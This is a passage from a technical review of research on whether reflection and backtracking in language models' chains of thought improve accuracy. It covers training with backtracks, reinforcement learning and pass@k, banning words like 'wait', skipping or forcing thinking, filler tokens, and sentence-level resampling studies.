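Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, directly varied the amount of backtracking in the training data. They wrote programs that produced worked solutions with a set number of wrong turns, each followed by a return to the last sound position. They fine-tuned models on these solutions and then applied reinforcement learning. The tasks included Countdown, Sudoku and Arc-1D, in which the model must work out a rule that transforms a row of coloured cells. The table gives the percentage of problems that two of their models solved, by the number of backtracks in each training solution.

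| Puzzle and model | None | One | Two (five in Sudoku) | Three (ten in Sudoku) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc-1D, Qwen 3B | 90.1 | 86.9 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
| Countdown, Qwen 3B | 38.9 | 69.7 | 60.8 | 32.4 |
| Sudoku, Qwen 3B | 14.4 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 0.0 |
| Sudoku, Qwen 7B | 11.8 | 20.8 | 32.1 | 28.0 |

Cai and colleagues conclude that harder puzzles need more backtracking. The zeros for Sudoku probably reflect failed training runs, since the smaller model did well with five backtracks but solved nothing with one or ten. The Countdown result is more consistent, because one backtrack was also best for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, Llama and a newer 2-billion-parameter Qwen.

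Arc-1D is the clearest case of directly trained competence. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen reached only 23.4% when trained by reinforcement learning without worked solutions, but 90.1% when trained on worked solutions that contained no wrong turns. The model mostly needed to learn what kinds of rules appear in the task, and examples of recovering from a wrong guess slightly hurt its performance.

In Countdown, by contrast, the model was less accurate with flawless solutions than with no worked solutions at all (38.9% compared with 47.9%), while solutions with one backtrack raised its accuracy to 69.7%. Part of this gain may come from longer outputs, which averaged about 109 tokens with flawless solutions and nearly 800 with one backtrack. Unlike Qin and colleagues, Cai and colleagues did not equalise the computation. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because outputs with three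 backtracks were almost as long and accuracy was lower than with no backtracks.

Cai and colleagues also fine-tuned models on wrong solutions written by earlier versions. After reinforcement learning, these models did about as well on most tasks as models that had been fine-tuned on correct solutions. The earlier versions rarely backtracked except in Countdown, so wrong examples can be useful without containing much reflection, perhaps because they show the model how to lay out its reasoning. This weakens one part of Gandhi and colleagues' case, because their success with wrong answers shows that the answers didn't have to be correct but doesn't establish that reflection caused the improvement.

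The wording of reflection is not enough either. When Cai and colleagues paired each question with a solution to a different question, the solutions still contained all the usual backtracking, but reinforcement learning then achieved almost nothing. One resulting model had learned to write as if it were reconsidering, but not to do the arithmetic that makes reconsidering useful. In Countdown, it rejected a total, went back to an earlier step and wrote that its new total of 933 matched the problem, then submitted an expression that equals −1,377.

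### New abilities or more reliable ones

If reinforcement learning only strengthens habits that a model already has, it might not add any abilities. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

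Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@100 is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99%. Reinforcement learning then raises its success rate to 80% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other. Average pass@1 rises to 40%, but pass@100 falls to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. After 450 steps of GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B's pass@1 on competition maths problems it had not trained on rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, but its pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. Given many attempts at each of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, a similarly trained model solved 19 at least once, and its base model solved the same 19 and four more. But several other reinforcement learning methods, run for less time, left pass@256 level with the base model's or slightly above it.

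The base model could also already reflect. In one printed response to an AIME problem about the possessions of 900 residents, it calculates that a negative number of them own all four items, recognises that this is impossible and starts again. It then finds another contradiction, tries a different approach and gets the correct answer, 73. But it gets there through two arithmetic errors that cancel out, putting one sum at 1,924 instead of 2,024 and another at 805 instead of 905. Yue and colleagues present this response as correct, so their examples may slightly overstate what the base model can do by valid reasoning.

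These results count against the idea that reinforcement learning created reflection, at least in models like these. They don't show whether reflection makes the trained models more reliable. Suppose again that each try succeeds 5% of the time, and that a model makes up to 32 tries within one chain of thought and always recognises a right answer. It will succeed in 1 − 0.95^32, or about 81%, of its chains. Checking and retrying could thus make success common without making any single try more likely to succeed. A model could also become more reliable by learning to start with the right method, and we can't use pass@k to distinguish between these two explanations.

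By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's chains of thought solved more problems than its base model at every k tested. Those chains contain a lot of reflection, but they also contain R1's mathematical knowledge and methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reflection.

Later studies dispute that base models set a limit. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that after reinforcement learning, the model could solve some problems it couldn't solve before but could no longer solve some others. Overall pass@256 can therefore fall even when the model learns to solve new problems. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests.

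In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that reads images almost never solved mazes longer than two steps. After GRPO, it could solve mazes of about six steps, and it solved about 10% of mazes with two turns, which the base model consistently failed. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tries to reconcile the findings by dividing training into two stages. Early training concentrates the model on answers that already work, which can narrow the range of problems it can solve. Prolonged training then leads it to explore, which widens the range again. Yue and colleagues saw only narrowing up to step 450, which would fit this account if their training ended in the first stage.

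Even if the maze-solving model really did become more able, it may have learned to read mazes better rather than gained from reflection. Experiments that change the reflection itself give more direct evidence of whether reflection causes such gains.

### Filtering out, penalising and rewarding reflection

In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), researchers had five models write solutions without expressing uncertainty, then fine-tuned each model on 800 of its own solutions that had correct answers. Every model scored lower on the 2024 AIME. A 32-billion-parameter model that had learned from R1 fell from 80.0% to 43.3%, and a 7-billion-parameter one fell from 50.0% to 30.0%. The models also corrected themselves less often.

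The larger model's drop was 11 of 30 problems, which is unlikely to be chance. But the published comparison is with the original models, not with copies fine-tuned on 800 ordinary solutions, so it doesn't show how much of the damage came from fine-tuning itself. The researchers also removed expressions of doubt in general, and these may do more than introduce checks, such as keep several possibilities open. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) similarly links worse reasoning to training that suppresses expressed uncertainty.

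Penalising wordiness during training can remove most reflective wording. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with and without such a penalty. The average maths response contained 7.3 words that signal reflection without the penalty and 0.6 with it. The responses also became much shorter, but the words became rarer even per thousand characters, falling from 0.75 to 0.21. By contrast, *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that such words rose from 3.6 to 7.5 per response when training penalised flawed reasoning. These counts show that training can easily change a model's style, but they don't show how the change affects accuracy.

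*Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) proposes a penalty on reflection that adjusts to the complexity of the problem. It motivates the penalty by reporting that wrong AIME answers contain more reflective words than right ones, and that accuracy falls as the number of reflective words grows. This is a weak reason to penalise reflection, because harder problems could lead to both more reflection and more errors. Adjusting for complexity at least reduces the risk of removing checks where the model needs them most.

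Outcome reward can also improve reflection without improving first answers. In *Confident First, Reflective Second* (2026), models answer questions about videos, reflect, and then give a final answer. Let q be first-answer accuracy, ρ the share of wrong first answers that reflection fixes, and δ the share of right ones that it spoils. Final accuracy is then

ρ(1 − q) + (1 − δ)q = ρ + (1 − ρ − δ)q

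With ρ = 0.4 and δ = 0.1, ten more correct first answers per hundred yield only five more correct final answers. A model that reflects well therefore gains less reward from improving its first answers. Consistent with this, reflection lowered accuracy before the reinforcement learning and raised it afterwards, while first-answer accuracy stayed flat. Kang and colleagues found nearly the opposite in maths models, perhaps partly because those models do much of their checking before they give any answer.

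Other experiments use reflection mainly as a way to learn. *ReflectRL* (2026) has a model diagnose and repair failed attempts at a problem, then gradually shifts the training to answering directly. An abrupt shift worked less well, which the paper attributes to the model not yet having absorbed what it learned from reflecting. The failed attempts also had to be coherent. When their steps were shuffled, or only their final answers were shown, the model did worse than if it had trained on direct answers throughout. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) trains programming agents only on written retrospection about their attempts, to test whether explaining what happened changes what they do next time.

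Methods like these could produce a model that gained much of its competence through reflection but no longer needs reflection to use it. Kang and colleagues' fine-tuning result, in which reflective texts mostly improved first answers, also suggests this. Such a model would support the reflection view of how competence arises, but it might be no better than others at detecting that a stored method had stopped working.

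### Whether the habit carries over to other tasks

If reflection is a general procedure, a model that learns it in one domain should use it successfully in others. In SCoRe, a model trained on one set of programming problems corrected itself on another, which is evidence of transfer between similar tasks. Gandhi and colleagues found transfer between less similar tasks. Habits that Llama learned from web pages of general mathematical writing helped it learn Countdown, though it still needed reinforcement learning on the game itself.

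Cai and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on one type of puzzle at a time, without worked solutions, and then tested it on the others. The original model solved 25.4% of zebra puzzles, in which clues determine who lives in which house. Training on any of six other tasks raised this to between 26.9% and 35.2%, but training on Countdown lowered it to 14.3%. Countdown was the only task where this training produced noticeable backtracking, so the habit did not transfer in any useful form. It may not have been useful on Countdown either, since the model tended to redo whole calculations instead of looking for the error.

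Higher scores in a new domain do not by themselves show that reflection has transferred. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, with another model grading the responses, improved performance in maths and programming almost as much as training on maths with checkable answers. The models answered without a long thinking stage, so written reflection probably contributed little to these gains.

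*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) measures checking more directly, by asking models to judge solutions. Reinforcement learning on one kind of task could make models better at judging a final answer but worse at judging the full reasoning behind it. A model trained to use tools over many turns did not show this weakness, and it was the best of the single-domain models at judging full reasoning, including on maths, programming and science questions. Using tools may teach a model to examine intermediate steps because it regularly sees the results of its actions. But this model was judging solutions on request, and a model that can find mistakes when asked may still not look for them while it works. R1 and QwQ often failed to look for them in Chen and colleagues' study.

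## Tests that remove, suppress or force reflection

A model that learned with the help of reflection may no longer need it. Researchers test this by changing what a trained model writes while it works on a problem. They ban the words that usually introduce a check, make the model skip its thinking stage, or keep it from finishing so that it reexamines its work. If accuracy changes, the text probably mattered, but unchanged accuracy is harder to interpret because the model may have done the same work in other words or in its activations.

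### Banning "wait"

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, suppressed reflective wording while models worked on problems. They listed 17 common words from QwQ's attempts at the 2025 AIME, including "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", "but", "check", "verify" and "again". They then made any token containing one of these words extremely improbable, so the models almost never wrote them.

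The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the 2023 AMC, the easiest of the three maths tests, and on the 2025 AIME, the hardest. In the last column, the model skips its thinking stage.

| Model and test | Normal | Words banned | Thinking skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, AMC | 91.3 | 95.5 | 72.5 |
| QwQ-32B, AIME | 66.7 | 68.0 | 40.0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, AMC | 90.0 | 96.0 | 80.8 |
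| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, AIME | 59.3 | 62.7 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, AMC | 97.5 | 96.7 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME | 66.7 | 64.4 | 20.0 |

The ban shortened responses by 13% to 31% and hardly affected accuracy. Counting the 2024 AIME as well, accuracy rose in five comparisons and fell in four, never by more than 6 points. Some of the gains may come from the scoring rule, which counted an attempt as wrong if it reached 32,768 tokens without finishing. A shorter response could score better just by ending in time, and this may have hidden some harm caused by the ban.

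Banning the words didn't stop the models from checking. On one AMC problem, Qwen3-32B found a root that didn't fit, discarded it, and tested its solution in both original equations without using any banned word. Without the ban, it derived much the same algebra five times. The experiment therefore shows that these models can do without the vocabulary and some of the repetition, but not whether they need the remaining checks.

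Many of the banned words may have had little to do with suspected errors. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, a 2025 study of a small model trained on R1's reasoning, inserting one "wait" made the word about a hundred times more probable over the next 20 positions. Some expressions of doubt in a chain of thought may therefore result from earlier ones.

The ban did more harm in smaller models. Wang and colleagues also tested versions of Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, which had been distilled, meaning trained on the outputs of a stronger model. Their scores on the AMC fell about as little as the 32-billion-parameter version's, but they fell by more than 5 points on the 2024 AIME and more than 12 on the 2025 AIME. Wang and colleagues suggest that distilled models depend on the form of the reasoning they copied, but the models' smaller size could also explain the difference.

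Distillation can't be the whole explanation, because the model in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* was also distilled, and had only 1.5 billion parameters. Penalising a shorter list of reflective words lowered its accuracy only slightly at each of five levels of difficulty. The harder problems or the longer list of words may explain why the Qwen3 models lost accuracy.

### Skipping the thinking stage

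In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) filled the reasoning section of the response with one sentence, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." The model then went straight to the written solution. They mainly tested R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model trained on R1's reasoning.

With no limit on length, the model was less accurate on single attempts at most of the tests when it skipped the thinking stage, but it used a fifth to a half as many tokens. On two sets of formal theorems, where a program checks each proof, it did as well without thinking and wrote less than a third as much.

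Ma and colleagues also compared the two methods under equal token limits. When a response reached the limit, a program made the model give its final answer immediately. With 700 tokens, the model solved 51.3% of the 2023 AMC problems without the thinking stage and 28.9% with it. At around 3,500 tokens, the model did better with the thinking stage if it had only one attempt, but skipping the stage was still better when it had two or more attempts and only one had to succeed.

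The result at 700 tokens is weak evidence about the value of reflection, because the program usually interrupted the thinking long before it was complete. The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a similar example of how a little thinking can be worse than none even when completed thinking helps. Its model, which answers questions about images, scored 68.9% without thinking, 61.6% with at most 1,024 tokens of thinking, and 76.0% with 16,000. *Broken Chains* (2026) likewise concludes that incomplete reasoning can mislead a model.

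Another comparison by Ma and colleagues is better evidence for directly trained competence. Even without its thinking stage, the R1-trained model clearly outperformed Qwen-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model with the same architecture, on both AIME tests and in programming. Training on long reasoning had evidently improved the solutions the model wrote directly. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that training on reflective text mostly improves first answers.

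Even without the thinking stage, the model wrote out its solution step by step and could check its work there. On programming tasks, skipping that stage barely shortened the output, so the model may have moved some of its reasoning into the solution.

Such compensation makes it hard to tell how much reasoning an experiment has removed. When Wang and colleagues tried to make QwQ skip its thinking on the 2024 AIME, it still wrote 7,980 tokens per problem, compared with 14,142 normally, and its accuracy fell from 73.3% to 46.7%. Qwen3-32B, which Alibaba had trained to answer without thinking on request, wrote 2,511 tokens instead of 12,720, and its accuracy fell from 81.3% to 25.3%. Qwen3-32B had the larger drop in both text and accuracy, but it also differed from QwQ in other ways. The runs without thinking were also limited to 10,000 tokens, which may have cut off some of QwQ's longer attempts.

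Removing the whole thinking stage also removes calculations, plans and first attempts, so the resulting drop in performance doesn't measure the effect of reflection alone. For example, a model may fail because it can't write down a subtotal, even if it didn't need to check it.

The effect of cutting reasoning short also depends on the test. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) stopped Qwen3.5-4B after 4,000 tokens and prompted it to answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, this raised its accuracy by 56.2 points over stopping it without the prompt and counting missing answers as wrong. By then the model could already answer many of the questions, though almost all of its responses would have continued. Some of the gain must come from guessing, since the questions are multiple-choice.

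On AIME problems, the same procedure added only 8.9 points, while the model reached 78.8% with 64,000 tokens of uninterrupted reasoning. The later reasoning was therefore necessary on the AIME problems, although testing only the science questions could have made most of it look redundant.

### Answering immediately

A stricter test allows no written reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, told models to answer 907 fairly easy competition problems immediately, with just a number. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.2% this way, compared with 90.6% when it was allowed up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning.

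When Opus 4.5 saw each question five times and wrote no working, it solved about half of the problems that it estimated would take a strong high-school student three to four minutes. One problem it solved this way asks how many ways police could handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. The model can therefore do several steps of work in its activations, and these could include some checking.

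Greenblatt also tested whether extra text helps regardless of its content. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 to the prompt raised Opus 4.5's accuracy to 51.0%, and 300 words of meaningless Latin worked equally well. Filler contains no information about the problem, but the network computes activations at every token, so it can do more computation before answering. With filler alone, however, the model can't write down a result and build on it.

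The filler closed about 6 points of the 45-point gap between answering immediately and reasoning first. Counting to 3,000 helped no more than counting to 300, so more filler wouldn't have closed the rest. Most of the benefit of written reasoning on these problems therefore seems to come from what the model writes. But that text includes all of the model's working, so the result doesn't show how much reflection contributes.

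Filler text doesn't improve accuracy in some models. GPT-4's accuracy on generated arithmetic problems was 10.5% without filler and 10.3% with it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 53.2% to 31.8% with filler but rose to 68.3% when the prompt repeated the problem ten times. Extra computation only helps if the model has learned to use it, and some kinds of text can lower accuracy.

Models are also getting better at answering immediately. The earlier Opus 4 solved 37.0% of the competition problems, 8 percentage points fewer than Opus 4.5. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that the ability to reason without writing improves as base models get better at predicting text, and with some changes to network architecture. A problem that needs written reasoning today may not need it in a later model,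 so reflection that now affects the answer could become redundant.

Memorised answers can distort all of these experiments. Greenblatt put together a new set of problems because Opus 4.5 could immediately answer 80–90% of past AIME and AMC problems, regardless of difficulty. A model that remembers an answer needs neither reasoning nor reflection, so well-known tests may make both look less useful than they are. However, Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern on the 2025 AIME, which was new when they used it.

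Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested whether the content of intermediate text matters by changing what models learned from. They trained small models to find paths through mazes, using records of a search algorithm as the intermediate text. Models trained with each maze paired with a record from an unrelated maze did about as well as models trained on correct records, and did better on some unfamiliar mazes. Even the models trained on correct records often wrote invalid searches before giving a correct path.

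In these models, text that looked like a search evidently didn't have to describe a search of the maze being solved. It may have provided extra computation, as Greenblatt's filler did. But each training example still ended with a correct path for its own maze, so the models could learn to solve mazes whatever the search text contained. When Cai and colleagues paired puzzles with solutions to other puzzles, both the reasoning and the answers were mismatched, and reinforcement learning then achieved almost nothing. Neither result shows whether a large model can do a long calculation without accurate intermediate steps.

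### Forcing another look

Forcing a model to keep thinking tests whether more reflection would help. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 examples of reasoning by a Gemini model, without reinforcement learning. Whenever the model was about to end its thinking, a program blocked the end-of-thinking marker and added "Wait". They called this budget forcing, a term that also covers ending the thinking early.

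In one example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and produces the marker that ends its reasoning. When the marker is blocked and "Wait" is added instead, the model goes through the letters again and finds three. Forcing the model to continue in this way raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 50.0% to 56.7%, or from 15 of the 30 problems to 17. The gains levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

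Muennighoff and colleagues also varied what the program added. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly when they let it stop and when they made it continue twice.

| What the program did | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the model stop | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| Continued, adding nothing | 50.0 | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| Continued, adding "Alternatively" | 50.0 | 92.2 | 59.6 |
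| Continued, adding "Hmm" | 50.0 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Continued, adding "Wait" | 53.3 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

Forcing the model to continue without a cue lowered its scores on MATH-500 and GPQA, so extra tokens didn't help by themselves. With "Wait" added, the model solved 14 more MATH-500 problems and answered nine more GPQA questions correctly than it did without a cue. The word mostly reduced the harm from forced continuation, since compared with letting the model stop, it gained one AIME problem, four GPQA questions and nothing on MATH-500.

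*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) argues that forcing the model to reason longer contributed little to *s1*'s well-known curve, in which accuracy rises with reasoning length. Most of the curve comes from cutting the model's reasoning short, which lowers accuracy because the model has to answer too early. Models not trained on long reasoning produce a similar curve.

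Wu then added "Wait" to the responses of several models on the 2024 AIME. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 77.8% with zero, one or two "Wait"s. It kept the same answer about 98% of the time, and more than half of its responses to the second "Wait" repeated its previous response word for word. The *s1* model changed its answer more often, but on some problems it went back and forth between right and wrong answers, so someone would have to know when to stop it to benefit from the changes.

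Other attempts to force reflection have not worked any better. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) reports that forcing lowered the accuracy of R1-distilled models in almost all cases, because the added text often overwrote useful partial work. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning with a limit of 4,000 tokens per attempt, then forced it to reflect with up to four rounds of "Wait". When the model could use up to 64,000 tokens, this changed its accuracy by 0.0 points on AIME problems, 2.7 on GPQA and 5.0 in programming.

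The same model shows how different forced reflection can be from a model's own longer reasoning. Given 64,000 tokens, the version trained with the limit used about 5,000 on an average AIME problem. The original Qwen3.5-4B used about 27,000 and scored 30 points higher. Forcing reflection recovered none of those points, though it added fewer than 3,000 tokens. Zavidnyi and colleagues conclude that the limit had taught the model a more compressed way of reasoning, and that it didn't score lower just because it stopped early.

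These experiments add checks when a model is ready to stop. By then, it may have already made the checks that were likely to help, and it may be unable to detect the errors that remain. Forcing more reflection could therefore add little even if earlier reflection helped a lot. A weaker model may stop while it could still find mistakes, which might be why the forced second pass in d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's study added 8 points in maths.

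Forcing reflection avoids the problem that attempts may run long just because they are going badly. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) sampled five solutions to each question from QwQ and R1 and found that the longer ones were no more accurate. Muennighoff and colleagues saw accuracy fall when they let their model write longer responses without forcing it to.

### Starting again from a conflict

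A more precise test compares different ways of continuing from the same point. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) did this with rebus puzzles, in which the arrangement of pictures and characters stands for a word or phrase. Solving one often means giving up a first interpretation. When one of the eleven recent models tested noticed a conflict, the rest of its chain of thought contained no effective revision between a third and two-thirds of the time.

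Guo and colleagues took chains of thought from two Qwen models and found the first point in each where the model had settled on an answer and then identified something that didn't fit. They had the model continue from there in four ways. They either kept or removed its earlier reasoning, and they had it either continue once or make three independent attempts and choose among the answers. When they removed the reasoning, they still gave the model the puzzle and a standard summary of the evidence and the conflict.

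The table gives results for single continuations. The last column comes from separate cases in which the model's answer was right at the point of conflict.

| Model and earlier reasoning | Kept the wrong answer | Corrected it | Spoiled a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus, kept | 34 of 60 | 6 of 60 | 1 of 22 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus, removed | 15 of 60 | 11 of 60 | 4 of 22 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, kept | 21 of 44 | 5 of 44 | 4 of 31 |
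| Qwen 3.8 Max, removed | 4 of 44 | 7 of 44 | 9 of 31 |

Removing the earlier reasoning made both models much less likely to keep a wrong answer, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The written reasoning therefore affected what the models did next, but here it mostly made them repeat their mistakes. A model can identify a problem in its reasoning and still be unable to abandon that reasoning while it remains in the context.

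Giving up a wrong answer rarely led to the right one. Without its earlier reasoning, Qwen 3.7 Plus dropped 45 of its 60 wrong answers but corrected only 11, compared with 6 when it kept the reasoning, a difference that could be chance. Both models also changed more right answers to wrong ones when the reasoning was removed. At the observed rates, removing it would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 62% of Qwen 3.7 Plus's answers at the point of removal were wrong, or about 78% for Qwen 3.8 Max. These estimates are rough because they rest on a few dozen puzzles.

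Independent attempts helped one of the models find the right answer. Qwen 3.7 Plus got at least one of its three attempts right on 16 of the 60 puzzles when its earlier reasoning was removed, compared with 8 when it kept the reasoning. But it chose the right answer on only 10 of those 16. Qwen 3.8 Max found the right answer on 9 of 44 puzzles either way and chose it every time. The independent attempts used about four times as many tokens, so some of the benefit may come from extra computation.

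Because of the summary of the conflict, the models in this test already knew what was wrong, so the experiment covers what happens after a mistake is found, not how well models find one. Removing the reasoning also made the input shorter, which might have helped by itself. Guo and colleagues had asked for the reasoning as part of the response, with the models' own thinking mode off or at its minimum. A model trained to backtrack might therefore recover more easily in its normal mode.

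### Which questions benefit

If reflection helps only on hard questions, a test of mostly easy ones can hide the effect. Suppose suppressing reflection lowers accuracy by 40 points on a tenth of the questions and doesn't change it on the rest. Average accuracy then falls by only 4 points, about as much as in many of the comparisons above.

In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Yang (2026) prompted models without reasoning training, including LLaMA-2 and Mixtral, to review their own answers with no outside feedback. This reflection improved results on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, but worsened them on HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from several documents. Reflection helped most when questions were hard and a model's first answers were unreliable.

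As with the forced second pass, when a model's first answers are mostly wrong, it has more mistakes to fix and fewer right answers to spoil. So a larger gain on hard questions doesn't show that the model reflects better on them.

Questions can also be hard for different reasons. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), longer thinking brought little or no gain on factual questions for most of the 14 models tested. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its higher settings, with almost no change in accuracy. A model can check a sum by doing it another way, but thinking longer usually won't give it a date it doesn't know.

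The rebus puzzle results suggest the same thing. When Guo and colleagues gave three models a description of the picture, accuracy rose by 10 to 16 points. Some of the models' failures had come from misreading the image, which reconsidering the answer may not fix.

These tests don't separate hard problems from unfamiliar ones, since an AIME problem can be difficult and still resemble hundreds in a model's training data. We would therefore expect the larger losses on the AIME if reflection helps models get past new obstacles, but also if hard problems only need more written working.

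## Tests of single reasoning steps and of internal activity

Banning "wait" or skipping the thinking stage changes many sentences at once, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show which of them mattered. Some researchers have therefore replaced or corrupted one sentence at a time to see whether the answer changes. Others have studied the network's internal activity to find out when the model reaches an answer and what that activity looks like when it backtracks.

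### Resampling from one sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured how much each sentence in a chain of thought affects the final answer. They chose ten hard maths problems that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solves between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one right and one wrong chain of thought for each. The chains averaged 144 sentences.

For each sentence, the model continues 100 times from just after it, and another 100 times from just before it, where it writes a new sentence in its place. Every continuation runs to a final answer. The sentence's importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of answers, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

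importance = Σ q(x) ln[q(x) / p(x)]

Here p(x) is the share of continuations that end in answer x when the sentence stays, and q(x) is the share when the model replaces it. If the sentence raises the chance of a right answer from 0.5 to 0.8, and all wrong answers are counted as one, its importance is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22. A sentence that lowers the chance from 0.5 to 0.2 has the same importance, so a high score shows that a sentence affects the answer, but not whether it makes a right answer more likely.

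The model often replaces a sentence with a paraphrase, which hides the original sentence's effect. If half of the replacements in this example were paraphrases that also led to 80% accuracy, q would be 0.65 for the right answer, and the importance would fall to 0.06. Bogdan and colleagues therefore count only the replacements that a language program rates as different in meaning.

Sentences that set out a plan, express doubt or backtrack scored higher on average than those that recall facts, calculate or check earlier work. In a Llama model trained on R1's reasoning, plans and doubts also scored higher than facts and calculations. Changing direction therefore seems to affect the answer more than checking does, which fits Kang and colleagues' finding that most reflection after the first answer confirms that answer.

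An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer at once. It gives a different ranking, in which calculations matter most. But a plan can't improve an immediate answer, because the model hasn't carried it out yet.

One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model starts towards an answer of 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. As the model pursues its first idea, the share of continuations that reach the right answer falls. In the thirteenth sentence, the model decides to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, and the share rises sharply, though the model still gets the problem wrong if it is forced to answer at that point. This strategy revision changed the result, but Bogdan and colleagues picked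 the example to illustrate their method.

In another chain of thought, doubt led mainly to more doubt. The model had to work out how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. It got 187 − 98 = 89 and wrote, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." This sentence raised the chance of each of five later doubts or checks by 25 to 32 percentage points. But the model had counted 48 fours in the units place instead of 49, and its final answer was still wrong.

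Bogdan and colleagues also examined attention heads, the parts of the network that determine how much each earlier token influences the current computation. Some heads concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks. Switching off the 512 heads that did this most, out of 1,920, lowered accuracy from 64% to 28%. Switching off 512 other heads in the same layers lowered it to 37%. The network thus makes some use of the sentences these heads concentrate on, even though checks had little effect on the answer in the resampling test.

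A useful sentence can also have a low importance score. If the model would have noticed the same mistake ten sentences later, replacing its first expression of doubt does not change the result, even though that doubt led to the correction. For this reason, several checks that could each catch an error may all score close to zero. *Thought Branches* (2025), a follow-up, resamples repeatedly to measure a sentence's resilience, or how readily its content comes back after removal.

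The results also depend on which problems and sentences are tested. A sentence can change the outcome a lot on problems that a model solves half the time, but hardly at all on problems it always solves. Bogdan and colleagues left out everything after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer, so their averages exclude most of the late rechecking that other studies count.

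### True and decorative steps

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tried to distinguish reasoning steps that a model uses from "decorative" ones. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, or deleted the step if it had no numbers. Then they made the model answer immediately and measured its confidence in the answer its full chain of thought had reached. They did this twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too.

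Suppose a model checks a sum. With the earlier steps intact, its confidence in its answer is 0.98 with the check and 0.97 with the check corrupted, a difference of 0.01. With the earlier steps corrupted, its confidence is 0.60 with the check and 0.10 with the check corrupted, a difference of 0.50. The True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two differences, here 0.255. This check is redundant when the earlier steps are intact, but it would help preserve the answer if they were wrong. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less, so both differences must be tiny.

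They tested eleven models, the largest with about a trillion parameters. On the MATH problems, the share of decorative steps was nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the decorative steps were calculations, but some were checks. In one example, a model has already found the side of an octagon, 10√2 − 10, or about 4.14 inches. It then writes "Wait, but let me compute" and recalculates the same expression to more decimal places. Every step of this recalculation scores below 0.005.

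Such a check fits the definition of performative reflection, since the model doesn't rely on it even when the earlier numbers are wrong. But the score depends on forcing the model to answer immediately, so it has the weakness that Bogdan and colleagues identified. A decision to try another method may score near zero and still determine what the model writes next. The score is better suited to a completed check, whose result is already in the text.

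Corrupting numbers is also an ambiguous test, because a model that notices a wrong number and corrects for it will give the same answer as one that ignores the step. On an easy problem, the model may be able to answer from the question alone, in which case no step will make much difference.

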